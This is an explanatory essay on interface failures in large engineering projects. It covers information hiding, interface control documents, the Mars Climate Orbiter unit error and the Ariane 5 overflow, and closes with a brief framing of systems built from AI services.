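# Interface and integration failures in large engineering projects, and what they imply for systems built from AI services

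## What an interface is and how sound parts can fail together

In systems engineering, an interface is everything that one part of a system relies on in another: data, units, timing, physical fit, permitted ranges, and what the other part does after a fault. Integration is the work of joining separately built parts and testing that they work together. Large projects need both because no single team can build an airliner, a spacecraft or a national health insurance website. Managers split the system into parts (decomposition), assign them to different teams or companies, and put the results together later. Several of the best documented engineering failures since the 1990s began at interfaces, and in some of them every part met its own specification.

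### Why projects divide the work

In *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1971), the computer scientist Parnas listed what programmers hoped to gain by dividing a program into modules. Separate groups could work with little need to talk to each other, which would shorten development. A group could change its own module drastically without disturbing the rest, and a newcomer could study the system one module at a time. But Parnas also noticed that the systems people cited most often as troubled were highly modular. Dividing a program was evidently not enough, and a lot depended on where it was divided.

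Parnas showed this with a small indexing program. It takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. He divided the program into modules in two ways. The conventional design gave each processing step its own module, and each step read tables that earlier steps had left in memory, so every team had to know the exact layout of those tables. In the alternative, one module stored the lines, and the others read the text by calling its functions, such as one that fetched a given character of a given word. If someone later changes how the characters are stored in memory, every module has to change in the conventional design, but only the storage module has to change in the alternative. Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce identical running programs, even though they differed in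 what each team had to know about the other modules.

He called his criterion information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the others, preferably a decision that is likely to change. His own design broke this rule. The interface to his module for the shifted lines specified a particular order, which no other module needed, and this ruled out a simpler version that would have produced the lines already alphabetised. Parnas classed this as a design error, which shows that an interface can specify too much as well as too little.

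Parnas saw a module primarily as a unit of work that a manager assigns, and only secondarily as a piece of code. Hardware engineers draw boundaries in much the same way. NASA's *Interface Management*, a section of the agency's systems engineering guidance, lists contractor arrangements among the factors that determine where interfaces must exist. The location of a boundary may therefore follow from a contract, even if many things need to cross it there.

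### What an interface contains

The NASA manual *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control* (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, 1997) defines an interface as a design feature of one piece of equipment that affects a design feature of another. Parnas had taken a broader view in a 1971 paper, which the blog post *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016) summarises. He defined the connections between modules as the assumptions they make about each other, and he thought it dangerous to count only the data and control signals that pass between them. Engineers can therefore change a part freely as long as they violate no assumption that the rest of the system makes about it.

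Some of these assumptions are not documented. A developer of Hadoop, a system for storing very large data sets, gave an example in a comment under that post. Hadoop's file system happened to let several threads of a program write to the same stream safely, although the Java specification did not require it. HBase, a database that runs on top of Hadoop, came to depend on this. When the Hadoop developers added an encrypted version of the stream without the same protection, HBase broke. The developers had never promised thread safety, but they had to treat it as part of the interface.

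An interface can be described in layers. Suppose one company builds a pressure sensor and another builds the computer that reads it and opens a relief valve.

| Layer | What the two companies have to settle | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fit | Connector, mounting, wiring, heat, access for repair | The plug fits, but a technician cannot reach it |
| Data format | Number of bits, their order, the structure of a message | The computer reads the bytes in reverse order |
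| Meaning and units | What the number measures, and in which unit | The sensor sends kilopascals and the computer expects pounds per square inch |
| Permitted range | Lowest and highest values, and the conditions in which they hold | A pressure above the expected maximum is too large for the computer's number format |
| Timing | How often readings arrive and how old they may be | The computer acts on a reading from before the pressure rose |
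| Behaviour after a fault | What a broken sensor sends, and what the computer does then | The sensor sends zero, and the computer treats zero as a safe pressure |
| Ownership | Who may change the interface, and who has to agree | The sensor company changes the unit in an update and tells nobody |

The NASA manual by Lalli and colleagues lists sixteen types of data for mechanical interfaces alone, including the corrosion that two touching materials can cause and the room a person needs to do maintenance. Its list for software includes message format, the definition of each data element, timing, and procedures for detecting and recovering from errors. The manual also has a category for supplied services, such as electrical power or cooling water, which involve most of the layers above. Cooling water, for example, needs a pipe that fits, a temperature within limits, and a plan for when it stops.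 Two components can have an interface even if they don't touch and nobody drew one, because noise from one can travel through a structure and shake the other.

Some layers are much easier to get right than others because mistakes in them show up early. A connector of the wrong shape stops the assembly on the bench, but a value in the wrong unit is still valid as a number, so the software that receives it will keep computing. Mistakes about range or about behaviour after a fault can stay hidden even longer, because they have no effect until an unusual value or a fault occurs.

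The other layers all depend on ownership. Lalli and colleagues want the owners of both sides to approve the interface document, and they recommend an independent custodian for it, with no stake in either piece of equipment. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a United States military handbook on configuration management, adds that the parties need to be legally responsible to each other, since well-meant technical agreements can collapse when money gets tight. The manual by Lalli and colleagues calls a missing piece of interface information a "void". It recommends recording every void, putting rough limits on the unknown value, and scheduling a date for settling it, though this works only for voids that someone has noticed.

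### How the number of pairs grows

Each of *n* parts could in principle connect to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairwise interfaces is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred parts form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. If the engineers had to settle all seven layers for every pair in the hundred-part system, they would have to agree on 34,650 items.

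Designers of sensible projects leave most pairs of parts unconnected. If each of the hundred parts connects to only four others, the system has 200 interfaces, about 4% of the possible number. The basic reason, given by Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) in an early paper on program design, is that fewer and simpler connections between modules make it easier to understand one module without looking at the others. Air traffic control applies the same idea. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how its designers split the airspace into sectors and the flight into phases, with a few tightly controlled handoffs between them, and kept enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake in time.

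Engineers often lay out the pairs of parts in an N-squared diagram, a grid with the parts along the diagonal. The other cells show what one part passes to another. In a good design, most of them are blank. A blank cell records only the designers' belief that nothing passes there, and they may have missed vibration, heat or a shared power supply.

The formula also leaves out accidents that need more than two parts, and a hundred parts form 161,700 possible groups of three. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, and 193 people died. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, recounts that the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the ship's upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew took on ballast to lower the bow. The man whose job was to close the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see the doors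 from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. The ship was moving fast in shallow water, and its car deck had no dividers to stop water from rushing to one side. A sister ship had once sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. The crewman's missed task led to the capsizing only in combination with the harbour, the hull, the schedule and the missing light, and Leveson stresses that the people responsible for each of these could not see how their decisions affected the others.

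Researchers disagree about how far designers can avoid such combinations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unplanned ways and whose failures spread quickly. He doubted that adding safety devices would solve the problem, because each device is one more part. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy but think he is too pessimistic, since engineers can also simplify a design and loosen its connections, usually without giving up its basic goals. They concede that tight coupling often makes a system more functional and efficient, so loosening it involves a tradeoff. Air traffic control, which divides airspace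 into sectors with empty space between them, is good evidence that this approach can work, but it is weaker evidence for a machine like the Space Shuttle, which engineers cannot divide that way.

### When no component fails

Leveson distinguishes component failure accidents, the familiar kind in which something breaks, from component interaction accidents, which arise from the way the parts act on each other and may involve no failure. The distinction depends on a strict definition of failure. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. A component that meets its requirements has not failed, even if the result is a disaster.

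Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and which engineers expected. But the people who wrote the onboard software had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Making them more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the legs would still have produced the signals and the software would still have shut down the engines.

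Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Reliability is the probability that a component meets its requirements over time under given conditions, so it is of little use to an engineer if those requirements are wrong for the surrounding system. Improving each component or adding a spare protects against random breakage. Design errors aren't random, so a spare will usually have the same ones as the original.

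Ladkin (1999) points out that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst has divided the system. If the analyst treats the lander's legs and engine software as a single "landing subsystem", then that subsystem failed, because it was supposed to cut the engines after touchdown and cut them early. Leveson's category is still useful, but whether "no component failed" is true depends on how the system is divided. In practice, the division that matters is how people shared out the work, because that determines who was in a position to notice the problem.

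### Three ways for an interface to fail

Accident reports tend to use "interface failure" for three different things. In a **broken specification**, the teams had agreed what should cross the boundary, but one side delivered something else. In a **gap**, both sides met the specification, but it left out the condition that mattered. In a **false assumption**, both sides met the specification and the design addressed the condition that mattered, but it relied on a false belief about the world.

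Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 after ground software violated the interface specification by supplying thruster data in imperial units instead of metric ones. Ariane 5 destroyed itself on its first flight in 1996 because of a gap in a specification. Its guidance software, inherited from Ariane 4, met a specification that did not cover the new rocket's faster trajectory. The design of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, relied on the false assumption that pilots would recognise and correct a wrong activation of its flight control software within seconds.

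Only gaps and false assumptions involve correctly built parts that failed together, although people often describe all three kinds of failure that way. The orbiter's ground software was built incorrectly because it departed from a written requirement. By Leveson's definition it was a failed component, even though the program ran smoothly, so an interface failure is not always an interaction accident. The Mars Polar Lander belongs with the false assumptions because its design specified what a signal from the legs meant, but the specified meaning was wrong.

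A gap can be hard to tell from a false assumption, since people usually leave a condition out because they assume it will not arise. A workable test is whether the agreed design dealt with the condition at all. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An inspector who compares the product with the document can find a broken specification but, however careful, will pass a product whose specification has a gap or rests on a false assumption. Finding a gap requires asking what the document omits, and finding a false assumption requires checking the document against the world, for example by watching what real pilots do.

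### AI services

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task for a client, which may be a person, a program or another AI system. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that very capable AI could take the form of comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of such systems that includes services for developing new ones. Its broad abilities would come from combining focused services. Agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by choosing and using tools, would be one kind of product in the collection rather than the driver of progress. This would be decomposition on a very large scale. Every service would rely on others for data, meaning, range, timing and behaviour after a fault, so the record of how engineers have managed those dependencies, or failed to, is evidence about whether the collection would work.

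## Interface control documents and the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

Aerospace and defence engineers manage the dependencies between parts through a set of procedures called interface management. *Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE)* (Vipavetz, Shull and colleagues, 2016) describes its goal as identifying, defining, controlling and verifying interfaces. The central record is the interface control document (ICD), which sets out what passes between two parts and in what form, and which neither side may change alone. The Mars Climate Orbiter project had an ICD for the data file behind the loss of the spacecraft, and it specified the right unit, so the case is a good test of how much a correct document helps.

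### Finding and defining interfaces

Engineers start identifying interfaces long before anyone has built a part. According to NASA's guidance on interface management, they go through the concept of operations, which describes how people will use the finished system. They note where each interface starts and ends, what triggers it and any special characteristics. They add more interfaces as the design takes shape.

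An N-squared diagram helps them avoid skipping a pair of parts. *Appendix D* of the handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) gives the usual convention, in which outputs run along the rows and inputs run down the columns. Lalli and colleagues draw a diagram for twelve pieces of equipment on an orbiting platform, including thrusters, antennas and gyros, and mark the connected pairs as electrical, mechanical, a supplied service or some mixture of these. A small diagram for part of the Mars Climate Orbiter project could look like this, with the names moved from the diagonal to the margins:

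| Output from | To the spacecraft | To the thruster software on the ground | To the navigation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spacecraft | – | Data on each thruster firing | Radio signal for tracking, and the spacecraft's own figures for its changes in velocity |
| The thruster software on the ground | (blank) | – | File of thruster data |
| The navigation team | Course corrections, by way of the operations team | (blank) | – |

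Once engineers know an interface exists, they write requirements for it. NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* contains an outline for these requirements, with headings for the coordinate system on each side, for measurement units with their tolerances and conversions, and for message timing and error correction in software. Other headings cover who may approve changes and which document takes precedence if two conflict.

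The requirements come in pairs, one for each side. In an example from INCOSE, one system has to transmit a command within 5 milliseconds of an input, and the other has to carry it out within 4 milliseconds of receiving it. Both requirements refer to the same table in a shared document for the command's definition. If the definition changes, engineers update only that table, so the two teams are less likely to end up with different versions.

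The ICD serves as that shared document, recording the design both sides have agreed on, whereas requirements state what each side has to achieve. According to INCOSE (2016), before writing an ICD each side has to know the characteristics of both systems where they meet, the characteristics of whatever crosses between them, and the medium it crosses by, such as bolts, wires or pipes. Lalli and colleagues add that an engineer should be able to judge from the ICD alone whether the two sides are compatible. They also want it to be short. In ICDs from across the US government, they found that engineers rarely needed more than half of the technical information to define the interface.

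Standards are better at listing what a specification should contain than at explaining how to produce one. Davies (2020) criticizes IEEE 1220, a systems engineering standard, for leaving interface definition to the last activity of each stage, and says that even the better standards lack a proper process for producing the specification they require.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for the orbiter's thruster data file. The unit comes from the project's real specification, and everything else is illustrative.

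| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | The impulse (force multiplied by time) that each thruster delivers in a firing, with the start time, the thruster's number and the spacecraft's orientation |
| From and to | From the spacecraft operations team to the navigation team |
| Unit | Newton-seconds. Every record carries the label "N-s", and the navigation software rejects any record without it |
| Sign convention | A positive value means a push on the spacecraft along the positive axis of its own coordinate system (the exhaust goes the other way) |
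| Range | 0.05 to 20 newton-seconds for each firing |
| Rate | One record for each firing, within six hours. Both teams plan for at most two firings a week, and the operations team gives notice before the number rises |
| Behaviour after a fault | If data on a firing are missing, the software writes "no data" and never zero. The navigation team makes its own estimate and opens a problem report |
| Verification | Before launch, the teams run a test firing through the whole chain of software and compare the result with an independent calculation |
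| Changes | Both teams have to sign |

Most of these lines would not prevent a unit error. Suppose a firing delivers 4.45 newton-seconds and the software writes 1, which is the same impulse in pound-force seconds. The number is within the range, has the right sign and arrives on time. The label helps only if the programmer had the unit right, because a program can print "N-s" after a number in pound-force seconds. The verification line is most likely to expose the error, because it makes people compare the file with a figure from another source.

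### Agreement, change and verification

An interface working group, with technical staff from both sides, negotiates the ICD and any changes to it. Lalli and colleagues insist that its members have the power to commit their organisations, since otherwise every agreement has to wait for someone outside the group. Contractors on a government project often have contracts only with the government, not with each other. *MIL-HDBK-61A* provides for this with an associate contractor agreement, in which the companies settle how they will define the interface and protect each other's proprietary information. The Aerospace Corporation's *2.2.4*, a list of interface tasks for space programmes, calls for the government to lead the process so that someone can resolve conflicts between contractors.

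Lalli and colleagues recommend a procedure in which a custodian circulates a first version and the participants have 30 working days to comment. The custodian then proposes how to resolve the comments and allows two weeks for replies. Silence can count as agreement if everyone knows this in advance. This rule keeps a large project moving, but it also lets the custodian record the consent of a team that never read the proposal.

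The owners of both sides then sign, or "baseline", the ICD, which makes it the only official definition of the interface. Lalli and colleagues recommend baselining as soon as the drawings contain 10% of the necessary information. They expect 80% of the detail by the preliminary design review and about 99% by the critical design review, after which fabrication can begin. Any participant can request a change to the signed version by describing it, justifying it and explaining what will happen if the others refuse. NASA requires unanimous approval for interfaces that need approval from all sides.

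The last step is to check the product against the document. The NASA handbook recommends a matrix that lists every requirement containing the word "shall", with its source and verification method. Lalli and colleagues prefer an independent third party to do the checking, and want it done at the highest practical level of assembly, where more of the real connections are in place.

The handbook distinguishes this kind of verification, which checks that a product meets its specifications, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended purpose. The orbiter's loss began with a failure to meet a specification, which verification should catch.

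### How the wrong unit entered the trajectory

The main account of the loss is NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). NASA launched the orbiter on December 11, 1998, to study the weather on Mars and to relay signals from Mars Polar Lander, which was due to arrive about ten weeks later. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA centre in California, managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. JPL's navigators therefore depended on Lockheed Martin for information about what the thrusters were doing.

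The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are flywheels inside the body. When a wheel spins up in one direction, the body turns in the other. If an outside force keeps twisting the spacecraft the same way, the wheels have to spin faster and faster to hold it still, until they approach their limit. The spacecraft then fires small thrusters to hold itself steady while the wheels slow down, a procedure called angular momentum desaturation. The firings push the spacecraft slightly off its path, so the navigators have to include each one in their calculations.

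After a thruster firing, the spacecraft sent data to the ground, where a program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") processed them and wrote the results to a file that the navigators used to model the push. The file's Software Interface Specification, which served as its ICD, required the impulse in newton-seconds, but the program wrote it in pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft's onboard software did the same calculation correctly in metric units.

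A hypothetical firing gives an idea of the size of the error. The change in velocity is the impulse divided by the mass:

Δ*v* = *J* / *m*

The launch mass was 629 kg. Suppose that the thrusters deliver 4.45 newton-seconds in total, which is 1 pound-force second.

- The real change in velocity is 4.45 / 629 = 0.00707 metres per second, or 7.07 millimetres per second.
- The file contains the number 1, which the navigation software takes to mean 1 newton-second. It calculates 1 / 629 = 0.00159 metres per second, or 1.59 millimetres per second.
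- The difference is 5.48 millimetres per second, so the navigators miss 78% of the push.

At that speed the spacecraft drifts about 474 metres a day from where the navigators think it is, or about 47 km in 100 days. This rough figure treats the drift as a straight line and leaves out the Sun's gravity, the fuel the spacecraft had used up, and the tracking data that navigators use to correct their estimates. But it shows how an error of a few millimetres per second can matter on a journey of more than nine months, and the orbiter made many such firings.

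### Why the thrusters fired so often

Desaturation firings happened 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected because of the small pressure that sunlight exerts. Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft that the same navigators were flying, had solar arrays on both sides, so the pressures on them largely balanced. Mars Climate Orbiter had a single 5.5-metre array on one side. Sunlight on it kept twisting the spacecraft, and the wheels had to keep compensating.

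The designers had foreseen this twisting and originally planned to turn the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, so that each day's twist would cancel the previous day's. Engineers called this "barbecue" mode. Later studies concluded that the daily flip was unnecessary, and the project dropped it. That may have been a reasonable decision for the spacecraft, since the thrusters could deal with the extra momentum. But it greatly increased the number of thruster firings that the navigators had to model, and nobody told them about the change.

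### Why tracking barely showed the error

Navigators can check their calculations by tracking the spacecraft's radio signal. The frequency of the signal shifts as the spacecraft moves towards or away from Earth (the Doppler effect), and from this they can measure its speed along the line of sight very precisely. Sideways motion has almost no effect on the frequency. If a push makes an angle *θ* with the line of sight, the tracking data show only

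Δ*v* cos *θ*

If the missing 5.48 millimetres per second in the example were at an angle of 85 degrees, the navigators would see a discrepancy of only 0.48 millimetres per second.

The thrust from the orbiter's desaturation firings was mainly perpendicular to both the flight path and the line of sight from Earth. It therefore pushed the path sideways, in this case closer to Mars, and the navigators could hardly detect the component of the error that most changed the altitude at arrival.

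The orbit estimates did show some signs of trouble, however. The navigators estimated the orbit using Doppler data, range data (the distance to the spacecraft), and both together. The Doppler-only estimates consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did, and the team never found out why. The estimates of the closest approach also kept falling over the last two weeks.

| When | Closest approach to Mars |
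|---|---|
| September 8, 1999: the target of the last planned course correction | 226 km |
| The week after the correction on September 15 | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine burn on September 23 | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

Engineers considered 80 km the lowest survivable altitude. Their estimates improved near the end because the pull of Mars, which depends on the spacecraft's distance, became strong enough to measure. The main engine started at 09:00:46 UTC. The spacecraft's signal disappeared as it passed behind Mars, 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never came back. The board concluded that the spacecraft either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went back into orbit around the Sun.

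The operations team's one possible way to save the orbiter was a fifth course correction to raise its orbit. People discussed it shortly before the burn, but nobody had finished the necessary analysis and tests, and the command sequence already on board left no time for it. The correction might also have kept the orbiter from reaching its final orbit before the lander needed it as a relay. The board thought that neither the navigators nor the spacecraft team fully understood how important the correction was. The decision not to make it is easier to understand given that even the 110 km estimate was above the minimum survivable altitude.

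The wrong unit and the frequent thruster firings probably destroyed the orbiter only in combination. The spacecraft arrived about 169 km below its target. If the error had grown in proportion to the number of firings, the number the navigators expected would have put it only about 12 to 17 km too low, at an altitude of well over 200 km. This calculation is crude, since the real error may not have grown proportionally, but it suggests that the orbiter could have survived the wrong unit if it had fired its thrusters as rarely as expected. It could also have survived the frequent firings with the right unit, because the navigators would have modelled them correctly. An inspection of the file could have found the wrong unit, but the frequent firings were a change in how the spacecraft flew, and their effect on navigation was easy to overlook.

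### The chances to catch it

The project could first have caught the error before launch with an end-to-end test, by running a firing with a known effect through SM_FORCES, the file and the navigation software, and comparing the result with the known effect. A single firing would have been enough, because the error was the same factor every time. The NASA board found no sign that the project had done such a test. It also found that the developers of the thruster software had not used the interface specification properly and needed training in why it mattered. The navigators who would later rely on the file could not help catch the error before launch, because they joined shortly beforehand and took no part in the design reviews or in testing the ground software.

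For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the file because it had formatting errors and incorrect data on the spacecraft's orientation. The contractor emailed them whenever a desaturation was happening, and the navigators worked out its effect from the timing. By April 1999 the programmers had corrected the format. These errors were hard to miss because they made the file unusable, whereas a file with the wrong unit could still be used.

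Five months before the loss, and within about a week of starting to use the corrected files, the navigators could see that something was wrong with how the firings were being modelled. They tried to resolve it by email and did not file a report in the project's formal problem-tracking system, known as Incident, Surprise, Anomaly. Some members of the team did not know what that system was for. This mattered because an email can go unanswered, while a formal report stays open until someone closes it.

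The spacecraft routinely calculated its own velocity changes in the right units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. They had assumed that the orbiter was much like Mars Global Surveyor, so they had not learned enough about it. The board thought that comparing the spacecraft's figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error.

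Few people were in a position to connect these facts. The operations organisation was flying three missions at once, and only a team leader and one navigator handled the orbiter's navigation. The organisation had no systems engineers of its own and no mission assurance manager, whose role could have included checking that the file met its specification. According to NASA's second report on the loss, the mission ran under the agency's "Faster, Better, Cheaper" philosophy, which was meant to encourage innovation and productivity. The first report describes a widespread belief, after 30 years of successful navigation by JPL, that orbiting Mars was routine.

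On September 27, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the velocity changes. Two days later the teams had found the factor of 4.45. This is the best evidence that poor communication was a large part of the problem, because the teams already had the information they needed and found the error quickly once they looked together. They were also looking much harder by then, since they knew that something had gone badly wrong.

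People at NASA described the cause in different ways. The board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in the thruster software, and eight contributing causes. It followed NASA's definition of a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain that someone could have controlled. JPL's director, Edward Stone, emphasised the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error" (*Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*). Tom Gavin, a senior JPL manager, described the cause as "an end-to-end process problem" and argued that one error of this kind should not have been able to destroy the spacecraft (*Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*).

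Gavin's description is more useful for other projects, because people will always make some mistakes with units. But some of the board's contributing causes have better evidence than others. The investigators already knew the spacecraft had been lost, and it is hard to say whether another navigator or a better-attended review would have saved it. The case for an end-to-end test is stronger, because it would have produced a wrong number that people could compare with a correct one.

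### What an ICD can do and what unit checking adds

The specification for the thruster file was useful even though the programmers did not follow it. It required metric units, so the teams had no need to argue over which side was wrong. A tester could also have checked the file against it, but no one did. Without the specification, both teams could have reasonably believed they were using the right unit.

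But a signed document has no effect on a program whose author does not consult it. The document may also have given false confidence to the navigators, who assumed the data were in metric units because the requirements called for them. An ICD can therefore make an error harder to notice if people take it as evidence of what the other side actually delivers.

How much the document covers also matters. Dropping the daily flip did not change the file's format or unit, so it would not have broken a specification limited to those things. For this reason, the sample entry above includes an expected number of firings, which would have required engineers to notify the navigators if they dropped the flip. But someone has to realise in advance that the navigators depend on that number. Formal contracts between components, discussed in a later section, can record such assumptions in a form that lets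 software check some of them.

After the loss, the board recommended that the Mars Polar Lander project verify its units throughout, audit all data passing between the two operations teams, and have the people who used ground software sign off on it. These checks are mostly done by people, who get tired and run out of time, but software can do some of the checking. In ordinary programs a quantity is just a number, and the programmer has to remember its unit. With automated unit checking, the programmer declares the unit once and the software tracks it through every calculation. If someone adds pound-force seconds to newton-seconds, the software either converts one of them or reports an error.

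The check has to compare units as well as physical dimensions. Pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure force multiplied by time, so a tool that checks only dimensions would accept either. The unit also has to be passed between programs along with the number. If the first program writes a bare number to a file, the second has to assume a unit, and even perfect checks inside each program will miss a mismatch between them. Writing the unit next to the number solves this, as long as the receiving program reads the label and the original declaration was right. If a programmer copies a thruster's performance in pounds from a data sheet but declares it to be in newtons, both programs will use the wrong unit.

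The orbiter's early files also contained wrong orientation data, written as quaternions (sets of four numbers that describe a rotation). Quaternions have no unit, so a unit checker would have accepted them. It would also accept a reversed sign. Comparison with independent data can catch unit errors as well as these, and the project had such data in the velocity changes that the spacecraft calculated for itself. A simple program that divided those figures by the ones from the ground software would have given about 4.45 for every firing.

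## Ariane 5 and software reused outside its range

The program that produced data in the wrong unit for Mars Climate Orbiter was adapted from one for an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor. Leveson writes in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the original code contained the conversion factor of 4.45, but nobody noticed it when they put in a new thruster equation. Reuse also led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, because engineers took software that worked on Ariane 4 and changed too little of it for a rocket that flew differently.

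Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana, and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It was carrying four science satellites called Cluster (Tim Furniss, *Flight International*). Le Lann's *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) put the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs ($370 million) and a year's delay. The main account is the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). It rests on unusually good evidence, because searchers recovered both of the rocket's guidance units near the launch pad, and the units' memories still held a record of the failure.

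### The flight

Ariane 5 calculated its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit sent the results to the flight computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles to steer. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup.

| Seconds from the ignition command | What happened |
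|---|---|
| −3 | The units entered flight mode, with a function called alignment still running |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The backup unit's software hit an error, and its processor shut down |
| About 0.05 seconds later | The active unit shut down because of the same error |
| Immediately afterwards | The flight computer swung the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's, as far as they would go |
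| About 39 | The rocket was flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, which tore the boosters away and triggered the self-destruct system |
| 47 | The alignment function would have switched itself off |

The error occurred in a calculation of "horizontal bias", a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software held it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. The horizontal bias exceeded 32,767, so the processor could not do the conversion and raised an exception, a signal that an instruction has failed.

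Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizontal bias peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 and grew in proportion to the velocity. The limit would have been more than three times that peak, a comfortable margin, but on Ariane 5 the value would have reached 50,000 and exceeded the limit.

Once both units had failed, the rocket had no guidance and the mission was lost. Another interface problem caused the violent turn that broke it up. A failed unit sent diagnostic information to the flight computer, which processed it as flight data and corrected for a deviation that had not occurred. Leveson recommends designing error messages so that a receiver cannot confuse them with critical data. Le Lann also counts the confusion as a design fault but accepts that fixing it would not have saved this flight.

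### Why the alignment function was still running

Before launch, an inertial unit must determine which way is down and which way is north. It does this by sensing gravity and the Earth's rotation, in a calculation that assumes the rocket is standing still. After lift-off that assumption is false, and the calculation treats the rocket's movements as sensor errors. The results are then meaningless and no longer needed, but one of them caused Flight 501 to fail.

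Ariane 4 kept the alignment function running so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly if they stopped it between about nine and five seconds before launch. Otherwise they would have had to repeat the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The ground equipment needed time to regain control of the rocket after such a hold, so the engineers let alignment continue for 50 seconds, about 40 of them in flight. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989.

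Ariane 5's launch preparation was different, so it could not use the feature. The project kept it for "commonality" with Ariane 4, and the Board presumed this was because people thought it unwise to change software that worked. Leveson agrees that changes often introduce errors, but points out that running unnecessary functions is risky too. She compares the decision with one that contributed to the loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999. The satellite's manufacturer had found that a filter in the launcher's software was unnecessary, but the project left it in for "consistency". An engineer later entered a wrong constant for the filter, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit.

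Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, objects to calling this software reuse. He drew on a paper by Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, which describes an older Ariane 4 unit with mechanical gyroscopes and code in assembly language. When engineers switched to laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the software in Ada but kept the old requirements. One of these was the calculation that later overflowed, which probably made sense only for mechanical gyroscopes. Ladkin is right about the origin of the fault, but the new unit also flew on Ariane 4, with practically the same software as on Ariane 5. The project therefore reused a working product as well as an outdated requirement.

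### Seven variables and four checks

The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four of them and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias.

The engineers did not protect all seven because each check takes processing time, and the project wanted the unit's processor to be busy at most 80% of the time. Such a reserve is sensible in a computer that has to deliver its results on time. Le Lann asked how the 80% limit was chosen and what the reserve was meant to guarantee, which the Board had not explained. The engineers reduced the risk of late results by accepting a risk of overflow that they believed to be negligible.

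The three remaining variables were left unprotected because they were thought to be either physically limited or to have a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the Board found that nobody had fully worked out what values the variable could take after lift-off, and it found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check. The source code did not refer to any justification, so an outside reviewer could see that only some conversions were protected but would have had to search a large body of documents to find out why. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, so it was not one programmer's oversight.

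O'Halloran later said, in an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020), that the software company originally had a guard against the overflow and removed it to reduce the load on the processor. The Board's report also gives processor load as the reason for the missing guard, but it mentions only the four protections that engineers added.

### The missing trajectory

A comparison with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have shown that the margin was gone, but the partners had jointly agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. The Board did not give the partners' reason, and Leveson calls the decision "very strange". The supplier met the specification as written. *Analogue-digital systems and the modular decomposition of physical behaviour* (2018) points out that software verification could have found the problem only if the specification had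 included the new range of values.

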